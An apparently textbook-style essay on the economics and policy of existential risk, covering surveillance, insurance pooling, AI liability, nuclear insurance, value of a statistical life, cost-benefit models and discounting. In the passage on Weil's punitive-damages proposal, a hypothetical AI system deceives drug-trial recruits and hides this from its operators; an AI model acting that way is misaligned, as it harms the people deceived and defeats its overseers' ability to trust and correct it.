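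If it is true, he argues, a general defence would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance, although one of the two would be enough against some particular dangers. Policing against a weapon that any individual could make would have to rely on constant surveillance of everyone.

Bostrom recognises that despots could use a surveillance system to protect themselves from rebellion, and he quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez that such a system would be hard to dismantle once it existed. He also recognises that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

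This risk also adds up over time. A 0.1 per cent chance each year that tyrants would permanently capture the system would become a 63 per cent chance within a millennium. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity might recover from that, but a permanent tyranny would be an existential disaster, so a government could reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by creating an existential risk.

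Bostrom replies that governments may act too late if they wait until the danger is obvious. A blogger might publish a way to misuse a new scientific result within days, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build. International agreements can take even longer. The superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He suggests that governments could build a system in advance and leave most of its powers unused, with safeguards such as requiring several independent parties to approve any search. A system designed in calm times might also keep governments from building a more dangerous one in a panic.

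These replies show that doing nothing is not automatically safe, but they do much less to show that people could keep the system under control. Bostrom accepts that building it in advance may make oppression more likely, and he leaves open how well the safeguards would work. He claims only that his argument gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and does not judge whether they would be desirable overall.

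The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues against surveillance even if existential risk is all that matters. A state with the power to prevent a catastrophe may have little interest in doing so, and might use its power to create new dangers. Vaccines, protective equipment and similar inventions could defend people without surveillance. Other critics worry that oppressive surveillance might radicalise people and so increase the number who want to destroy civilisation.

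A defender of Bostrom can answer that inventing a weapon and a vaccine at the same time would not guarantee safety, because the weapon may need to be used only once, while the vaccine has to reach people everywhere before it can protect them. A black ball is also, by definition, a technology that ordinary defences fail to stop. The disagreement then depends on whether any such technology exists, and nobody knows. If cheap defences can cope with every weapon that individuals are likely to obtain, universal surveillance would bring a large risk for little benefit.

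Governments can take precautions without resorting to universal surveillance. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. He warns that these would cover only some of the possible dangers, perhaps only for a while. Their advantage is that a later government could repeal them if they proved useless or oppressive.

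Quasi-option value applies to precautions as well as technologies, and it favours reversible precautions, provided people can expect to learn more before the danger arrives. A scientist who withholds a dangerous result this year can still publish it next year, but can't withdraw it once it is published. A temporary ban on one kind of experiment also keeps open the choice of whether to allow it later, as long as someone studies the danger in the meantime and legislators can still lift the ban.

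## Insurance and liability when everyone is exposed at once

When a house burns down, the insurer pays for a new one, and if a faulty heater started the fire, a court can make the manufacturer pay. Insurance and liability also discourage carelessness, because insurers charge more for dangerous houses and manufacturers want to avoid paying damages. But they work only if the insurer or manufacturer can still pay after the accident.

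### Why pooling works

An insurer can predict the average loss across many houses even though it can't predict whether a particular house will burn. Suppose each of n houses has a yearly loss with standard deviation s, which measures how far the loss typically differs from its average. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss per house is s/√n, so the average becomes more predictable as n grows.

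If the losses tend to happen together, with a correlation of r between any two houses, the variance of the average is

s²/n + (1 − 1/n)rs².

The s²/n part shrinks as the insurer adds houses, but the rest approaches rs² and stays there.

In the earlier example, each of 300,000 houses had a 1 in 300 chance per year of a $300,000 fire. The expected loss per house was $1,000 a year, and the standard deviation, s, is about $17,300.

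| Correlation between houses | Standard deviation of the average loss per house |
|---|---|
| 0 | $32 |
| 0.001 | $550 |
| 0.01 | $1,730 |
| 1 | $17,300 |

With a correlation of only 0.01, if one house burns, the chance that any other given house burns in the same year rises from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 75. That is enough to make the average loss typically vary by more than the whole $1,000 premium, and signing up ten times as many customers would barely reduce this variation.

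With a correlation of 1, either every house burns or none does. The insurer collects $300 million a year until the year it owes $90 billion, so pooling has not reduced the risk. It could save the premiums from quiet years, but it would need 300 years of them to cover the loss, and the fire might come in the second year.

### Who pays when the insurer can't

Insurers deal with correlated losses by sharing them with someone farther away. A wildfire that destroyed 10,000 of these houses would cost $3 billion, ten times the insurer's yearly premiums. The insurer therefore buys cover from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. The reinsurer also collects premiums in places that face floods, earthquakes or storms, which are unlikely to strike in the same year as the wildfire. If the loss is too large for reinsurers, the government can tax people whose houses are still standing, or borrow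 abroad and repay the debt over decades.

Each step brings in people who did not suffer the loss. If the whole species dies, there are no such people in another country or a later generation, and nobody is left to receive a payment.

Insurance can also fail in a catastrophe that people survive. If one region loses its harvest, an insurance payment lets farmers there buy grain from elsewhere. If harvests fail everywhere, there is too little grain to buy, and the payments only change who goes hungry. People would need food that had been stored beforehand.

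### How insurers have treated AI

When many policyholders claim at once, private insurance can run out at losses far below a global catastrophe, as insurers have recently found with AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that large American insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI claims from corporate policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that the broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation.

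Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a fault in one widely used AI model that led to thousands of claims at once. Failures at 10,000 businesses are close to independent if each uses different software, but a single fault can affect all of them if they rely on the same model.

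Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. But the limits can be low, so a $5 million policy might pay $500,000 on an AI claim, and some insurers exclude failures that hit many customers together. The law firm Jones Day, in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), points out that many AI losses still fall under older policies. It compares the new exclusions to the industry's earlier treatment of pollution and cyberattacks, and says insurers are also trying to sell AI cover as a separate product. Insurers may therefore be using the exclusions partly to charge for a risk they used to cover without noticing.

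The largest AI developers can buy far less insurance than their potential liabilities would require. In autumn 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Munich Re, a reinsurer, offered at most $50 million of cover against errors by AI models (republished in the *Hindustan Times* as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Specialist insurers put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, an AI insurer, said that these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some people in the industry want the American government to backstop the losses, which is the usual next step after reinsurance.

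Insurers are mostly worried about lawsuits over such things as false statements, copyright and lost data, so their reluctance is not evidence that they expect AI to cause extinction. Their prices would not reflect that expectation even if they held it.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Prices usually carry information about risk. If insurers charge twice as much for thatched houses, a buyer can infer that those houses burn more often or cost more to replace. Betting odds can also carry information about risk, but not about the risk of extinction. Bostrom joked that only a fool would bet on extinction, since no one would be left to collect the winnings.

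A ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out by 2100 is worthless, because its owner will either lose the bet or be dead. This is true whether the owner thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives will pay in every case where anyone is alive to spend the money, so it is worth as much as any other safe promise of $100 on the same date, however likely extinction is.

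Share prices have a similar defect. An investor who worries that a company's research might kill everyone gains no protection by selling its shares and buying another company's, because the investor would die either way.

Interest rates might still reveal a large existential risk that many lenders believed in, but not a small one. People who expect the world to end soon have a reason to borrow now and repay later. A lender who sees a 1 per cent chance each year that nobody will be alive to collect the debt should want about one extra percentage point of interest. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the extra interest is only a tenth of a point, which nobody could distinguish from the effects of inflation, economic growth and government borrowing.

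In *Apocalypse Next* (2024), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, the historian Stephen Davies argues that markets misprice risk and so fail to signal it. He cites the 2008 financial crisis as an example of how badly policymakers can misjudge risk. An investor who foresaw that crisis could make a fortune by betting on it, and such bets help to correct prices, but no investor could profit from foreseeing extinction. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2005), reviewing Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, writes that markets often respond well when a resource gradually becomes scarce and its price rises, but that a sudden catastrophe may come without any such signal.

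### Suing a company for more than it owns

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, is also meant to prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to avoid them. But a court can't collect more than a defendant has. Once the damages would take everything a company owns, an accident ten times worse would cost it nothing more. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, conclude that liability can't give an AI company a financial reason to take proper care against harms that exceed its value.

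Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among several levels of safety. The table uses his costs and probabilities to calculate the expected cost to the developer, which can lose at most $5 billion in court, and to society as a whole.

| Safety measures | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to company | Expected cost to society |
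|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A company that cared only about money would choose the basic measures, while society would be best off with the comprehensive ones.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence liability, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A careful company could then keep its assets even after a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to take more precautions. If courts regarded the advanced measures as reasonable care, the company would adopt them, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is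 better than an expected cost of $60 million.

On Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence liability would give the company too little financial incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures, although he thinks it too would provide a significant one. Even with no safety measures, the company can expect to lose only 2 per cent of $5 billion in court, or $100 million, so the threat of damages does not make it worth spending $200 million. Its managers might still do so out of conscience or concern for the company's reputation.

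After extinction, no court would exist to apply either rule. The company's owners would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But if they count only their own deaths, they ignore the deaths of some eight billion other people.

### The price of a nuclear accident

The American nuclear industry shows how a country can live with a risk that private insurers will cover only in part. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the law that Congress passed in 1957, when people generally thought companies would not build nuclear power plants without a limit on their liability for an accident.

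The owner of each site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance, the most commercially available. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor. This adds about $15 billion, and a possible 5 per cent surcharge would bring the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation. In 2024 Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

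Sharing the excess is a form of pooling in which the owners pay after the accident. It works because an accident at one plant leaves the other owners solvent, and it gives each of them a reason to care about safety elsewhere. But an accident at one plant can also cut the other owners' income. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time after the Fukushima accident of 2011. If the United States did the same, owners would have to pay for the accident when their own reactors were earning nothing. The law also limits each reactor's contribution to $24.7 million a year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount.

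No American nuclear accident has exhausted even the private insurance. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, the most expensive accident so far. The average site paid a premium of about $1.5 million in 2025. That premium contains little information about the worst accidents, because insurers would pay the same $500 million whether the damage was $1 billion or $100 billion.

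The Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident at a single American site would be capped at $47.8 billion. Compensation for the remaining $42 billion or more would depend on Congress.

Critics regard the limit as a subsidy because it protects owners from the full cost of a severe accident. Supporters answer that victims have an assured source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide. Both can be right, because a system can compensate victims well without giving companies enough reason to be careful. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil objects to copying the system for AI on these grounds. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so safety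 there does not have to depend on liability. In his view, nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe, so he wants its developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves.

### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

Weil would solve the judgment-proof problem by making companies pay for a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe. If an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages (a sum beyond compensation for the harm) to reflect the larger risk.

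He imagines an AI system in charge of recruiting people for a drug trial. It deceives some of them into taking part and hides this from its operators. The drug harms 100 people, who each lose $100,000, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. If the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost is $2 billion, and each victim would receive another $20 million.

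American courts would have to change their practice considerably to do this. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. They are also wary of awards that are many times the compensation, and here the ratio is 200 to 1. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's longer paper on the subject, also concedes that there is no precedent for basing these awards on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks legislators are more likely than courts to make the change.

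A jury would also have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. That is reasonable, but one small accident may not show whether the risk was 0.2 per cent or 0.002 per cent, and the award would be $2 billion at the higher figure and $20 million at the lower.

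If only one in ten systems with this level of risk causes an accident that leads to a lawsuit, an award of $2 billion covers on average only a tenth of the expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up for the cases that never reach court. The possible loss could also be much larger than $1 trillion. A 0.2 per cent chance of losing $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, has an expected cost of $200 billion. Few companies could pay that, so the judgment-proof problem arises again. Weil's method helps when the catastrophe would bankrupt the company but paying the expected cost would not.

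Weil acknowledges that his proposal would work badly if small accidents rarely came before large ones, because companies would not expect to pay. The cheapest way to prevent small accidents might also do little to prevent catastrophes. In the drug trial, for example, a better filter on recruitment messages might prevent the lawsuit without reducing the system's tendency to deceive people. Readers of the summary worried that companies would eliminate the warning signs and leave the danger. Weil agreed this was a risk and suggested tying punitive damages to how much the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

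Heavy damages may also discourage companies from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can make AI developers less willing to investigate and disclose new risks, which society relies on them to do. Aviation's confidential reporting scheme instead promised pilots that they would not be punished for reporting their own mistakes. Lawmakers could protect companies that report harmless near misses and still hold companies liable for accidents that injure people. However, a report might still help a later victim prove that the company had known about the danger.

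Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. An insurer would then examine each system before its release, and a company could not release a system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or set aside enough money of its own. With the limits insurers now offer, requiring tens of billions of dollars of cover would stop all but the richest companies. Requiring $50 million would be practical, and insurers would have good reason to investigate ordinary accidents. But they would lose the same $50 million in a catastrophe of any size, so they would have little more reason than the developer to worry about the largest catastrophes.

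A government could instead charge for the risk in advance, so that payment would not depend on a court surviving the disaster. In Weil's example, the company would be charged $2 billion when it released the system. Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be hard to implement because it is difficult to tell how much a developer's particular decision adds to the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues would supplement liability with safety rules that companies have to follow before an accident, and Ramakrishnan considers such rules urgent. Regulators would know less than Weil's jury, but they have to act on what they know beforehand when a disaster would leave no jury.

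## Cost-benefit analysis when the loss is the whole species

To charge a company for risking a catastrophe, a government first has to put a price on the catastrophe. Weil's example used $1 trillion. American officials who decide whether a safer road is worth building would put the same value on preventing about 70,000 deaths. Their method can be applied to human extinction in a few lines, and some economists think the answer is good enough to act on.

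### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in some accident this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average they would prevent one death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut:

VSL = $1,420 ÷ (1/10,000) = $14.2 million.

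The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, according to a table in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) that was last updated in March 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen with prices and incomes. Researchers get such figures by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by observing, for example, how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. These are small changes in risk, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $14.2 million.

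To apply the value of a statistical life (VSL) to extinction, an analyst multiplies it by the population and by the cut in risk. There are about 330 million Americans. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 330 of them on average, which is worth $4.7 billion. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would be worth $4.7 trillion, or $14,200 per American.

The American judge Richard Posner did a similar calculation in *Catastrophe*, but he valued a life at only $50,000 because he assumed people would pay almost nothing to avoid a very unlikely death. He still put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion, counting the six billion people then alive and another six billion in the future. In his review of the book, Wiener points out that economic theory doesn't support such a low value. When a risk is already small, halving it should roughly halve what people would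 pay to remove it, so the value of a statistical life stays about the same. At $7 million a life, Wiener calculates, the six billion people then alive would be worth $42 quadrillion.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Nobody could pay $42 quadrillion. The VSL is accurate only for payments that are small compared with people's incomes. An average American income is about $85,000 a year, so $14.2 million is 167 years' income. People can pay at that rate to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, but not to avoid certain death. Even the $14,200 for a cut of 0.1 percentage points is a sixth of a year's income, and somebody who had already paid most of that would be more reluctant to pay the rest. The huge totals are useful only as a step towards pricing a small cut in risk.

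The VSL also comes from people who risk their own lives while everyone else goes on living. A roofer who accepts extra pay for dangerous work knows that if he falls, his children will still grow up and may inherit his house. Extinction would kill his children too, so he might pay much more to prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of everyone's death than to prevent the same chance of his own. Some of that extra payment would be double counting, because the analyst has already included the children's lives. But it would also reflect the loss of everything he hoped would outlast him, which the analysis leaves out.

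An American analysis usually also leaves out foreigners. Wiener suggested in 2005 that the average VSL worldwide might be about $1.5 million, so including them would add a great deal to the total, though at a lower value per life. The method as described also leaves out people not yet born.

It is tempting to reply that the loss is infinite. But then any danger with a probability above zero would justify unlimited spending, and as Wiener says, people can imagine an endless number of dangers if they are willing to consider low enough probabilities. (Even finite losses can produce an infinite expected loss if their probabilities shrink too slowly, which is the subject of the next section.)

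### A case that ignores future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending on prevention, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war.

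If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 per cent. That leaves a 17 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. With a world population below nine billion, a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in one over the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley say that is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

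They then propose a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, AI safety research, and steps to make nuclear war less likely. They estimate its cost at about $320 billion over ten years and round this up to $400 billion. They assume the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

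- A cut of 0.1 points, multiplied by 5/9, lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the analyst discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

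The package passes, since its benefit of $646 billion exceeds its cost of $400 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive, and their $517 billion share alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley chose these numbers to be unfavourable to their conclusion. They think a 0.5-point cut in risk is more likely. With that cut, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

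The weakest number is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a large set of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, one-thirtieth of the initial 1.85 per cent. That sounds achievable, but if Ord's estimates are ten times too high, the package has to remove a third of all the risk, and nobody has shown that it could. Informed people differ on such probabilities by a factor of ten or more, so a sceptic can reject the result without disputing the method.

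A package of measures can also pass a cost-benefit test when some of them would fail it on their own. The waste-water system accounts for about $122 billion of the cost, and the calculation doesn't show whether the cheaper measures provide most of the benefit.

Part of the argument holds even if all the estimates of unprecedented disasters are wrong. One estimate puts the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1 per cent, and lowering it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect the pandemic measures to reduce the risk by at least that much and to cost less than $32 billion a year. This argument relies on the record of past pandemics, and it justifies most of the package's budget without considering extinction.

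### How much to spend on one risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses an economic model to find the best amount to spend on the risk from AI. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, starts with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output while facing a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. (Jones concedes that there is little sign that 4 per cent was the right amount.)

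In the model, a typical person divides each year's income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of the decade humanity either dies out or survives, and if it survives the risk is over. The person cares only about their own life. In the baseline case, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that. Spending the whole of one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and spending another year's GDP would remove half of what was left. After spending n years' worth of GDP, the risk is

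0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)ⁿ.

Jones values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The table shows his results. In every row except the last, he assumes that people give no weight to future generations.

| Assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
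| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. The zeros came from runs where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

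These shares look far too high on the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, or about $134,000 per person. In return, the risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 per person, about a quarter of what it costs.

The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 version of the model. Jones measures the value of life in years of income, but he counts the cost of ten years' spending as if it were one year's. With the full cost counted, optimal spending in the baseline case is zero, because the first $850 per person (1 per cent of a year's income) lowers the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth roughly $350.

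Jones's simpler argument doesn't have this problem. Someone who values their life at $10 million should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1 per cent risk of death. Over twenty years that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of an average income. But that is the limit for measures that remove the whole risk, and the amount worth paying for less effective measures depends on how much of the risk they remove.

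Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how much safety spending reduces risk. Their package costs about $1,200 per American and lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same money lowers it by only 0.005 points. The two estimates cover different dangers, so both could be right, but neither is based on any measurement of what safety spending achieves. If the risk from AI were 2.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if each dollar reduced the risk 2.5 times as much, the first dollar would be worth spending even in Jones's model.

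There is good support for the claim that cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more pandemic prevention and that governments fail to apply it. The same claim is plausible for cheap measures against other dangers, but much less secure for spending several per cent of national income on AI safety. Governments don't always apply the analysis to familiar risks either. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air-pollution rules, arguing that the figures implied more certainty than was justified.

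### The last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

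Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between the first two, but he believed the difference between the last two was greater. The Earth will remain habitable for a very long time, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild, nearly all of human history might still be to come, and a war that killed them too would prevent all of it.

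An analyst who uses only the value of a statistical life (VSL) has to side with the majority. With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99 per cent of them kills 7.92 billion. A war that kills everyone kills another 80 million, which is about 1 per cent of the total loss. Suppose a government could build a shelter that would keep 10,000 people alive through a catastrophe that killed everyone else, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they will need it. On average the shelter saves 100 lives, worth $1.42 billion, and the analyst should reject it if it costs more than that, whether or not those 10,000 people could start again.

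The total view in population ethics supports Parfit's answer. On this view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains across everyone who ever lives, so an extra happy person makes the world better even though nobody would have missed them. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, quote a low estimate of 10^16 people still to come if humanity stays on Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth ten billion lives on the total view, more than the number of people now alive.

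Person-affecting views reject that conclusion. In their simplest form, they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person. On this view, people who are never born lose nothing, so extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills. One difficulty is that policies also change who is born. If a country pollutes its rivers for two centuries, the people who live there afterwards may be different people from those who would otherwise have existed. The pollution has then made none of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong.

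Cremer and Kemp argue that too few people hold the total view for it to guide decisions that affect everyone. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that this doesn't show the view is false.

Shulman and Thornley object on more practical grounds that the argument from future people would justify too much. A government that accepted it in full would cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would remove it. They suggest that governments should fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and add projects such as refuges to the extent that people now alive want to pay for them. They claim this would lower existential risk by almost as much as a policy built on the total view. That is true only if most of the available safety is cheap,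 which is the same assumption that lets their package pass the cost-benefit test.

People can care about future generations without being willing to sacrifice everything for them. They might give future people limited weight, or think it would be terrible for the present generation to end what so many earlier ones had built. A cost-benefit analysis can include any such concern, but only after people have decided how much it matters.

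### A life in five hundred years

Suppose a government does decide to count future people. The usual procedure marks down their benefits by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of

B ÷ (1 + r)^t,

where r is the discount rate. At 5 per cent, 1.05^500 is about 39 billion, so saving one life today counts for as much as saving 39 billion lives in 500 years. At 1 per cent, it counts for as much as saving 145. Choosing between two ordinary-looking rates changes the importance of those future people by a factor of about 270 million.

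Discounting money is defensible. The British Treasury's guidance, *Discounting* (2026), builds its standard rate of 3.5 per cent from three parts. Two percentage points reflect that future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Half a point is for impatience, the preference for having something sooner. The last point is for "catastrophic risk", an allowance for large disruptions that project appraisals don't normally include.

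The argument about wealth doesn't apply to lives, because an extra year of life is not worth less to someone who is richer. The Treasury therefore leaves the wealth component out of its discount rate for health, which lowers that rate to 1.5 per cent. The standard and health rates both fall over time because nobody can be sure of the right values for the distant future. After 125 years, a benefit discounted at the standard rate counts for about 1/37 of its value, and a health benefit for about 1/5.

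Discounting for impatience is harder to defend when the decision makes other people wait. A person may prefer a holiday this year to a slightly better one next year, but it is not obvious why somebody born in 2300 should matter less than somebody born in 2030. The Treasury cites the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate change, which concluded that applying this kind of discounting to large and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present was not ethically defensible. For projects that last more than 50 years, the Treasury tells analysts to repeat the calculation without discounting for impatience.

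These rules are changing. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study the Treasury commissioned from the economists Freeman and Groom (2026), recommends a standard rate of 3 per cent. They propose 1.5 per cent for what they call social insurance, such as preparing for pandemics, because its benefits are greatest when society is doing worst. For effects more than 125 years away, they recommend that analysts use no fixed rate and instead describe the effects on people's welfare directly. Reuters reported on 4 September 2026 that the Treasury would cut the standard rate to 3 per cent.

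American policy has moved the other way. In 2023 the Biden administration lowered the main discount rate for analysing regulations to 2 per cent. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts that the White House budget office withdrew that guidance in early 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which uses 3 and 7 per cent. In April 2025 *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, by the office's director, Russell Vought, also restored the 1992 guidance for federal programmes. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) had illustrated the effect of the 7 per cent rate with a programme that prevents cancer decades later. At that rate, a benefit of $4,500 in 40 years is worth only about $300 today. After 125 years, the same rate reduces a benefit to about 1/4,700 of its value.

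The choice of discount rate doesn't matter much to Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because the benefits arrive within ten years. Using 3 per cent instead of 7 raises the value of their package from $646 billion to about $945 billion. The discount rate determines the result only when most of the value lies centuries ahead, as it does on the total view.

It makes sense to discount future benefits for the chance that nobody will be around to enjoy them, but a project that lowers that chance also lowers the correct discount rate for everything else. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent, society has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If a project permanently halves the yearly risk, the chance rises to 61 per cent, and every benefit due in a hundred years becomes about two-thirds more valuable. An analyst who uses a fixed discount rate would miss this increase, even though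 it may be the main reason to do the project.

### Several catastrophes at once

Analysts normally judge projects one at a time. If a bridge and a hospital are each worth more than they cost, the government should build both. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that this rule can fail for projects that prevent large disasters, because each project changes the value of the others.

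In one economic model, a catastrophe permanently destroys part of everyone's consumption, and preventing it costs a permanent share of consumption. Suppose there are two such catastrophes, and people would give up as much as half of their consumption to prevent either one. If preventing each costs 40 per cent of consumption, both projects pass a cost-benefit test when an analyst considers them separately.

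Under one common assumption about how much people dislike losing income, we can score each plan by multiplying the share of income it leaves by a safety factor. In this invented example, the factor is 1 if people prevent neither catastrophe, 2 if they prevent one and 3 if they prevent both.

| Plan | Income left | Safety factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prevent one | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
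| Prevent both | 0.36 | 3 | 1.08 |

The best plan is to prevent one of the two dangers and live with the other. In the model, the benefits of the two projects add up, while their costs multiply. The second project brings as much extra safety as the first, but paying for the first has left people poorer, so their remaining income matters more to them. Someone who would pay 50 per cent of their income to remove either danger alone would pay only 67 per cent to remove both, since paying 50 per cent twice would leave them with nothing.

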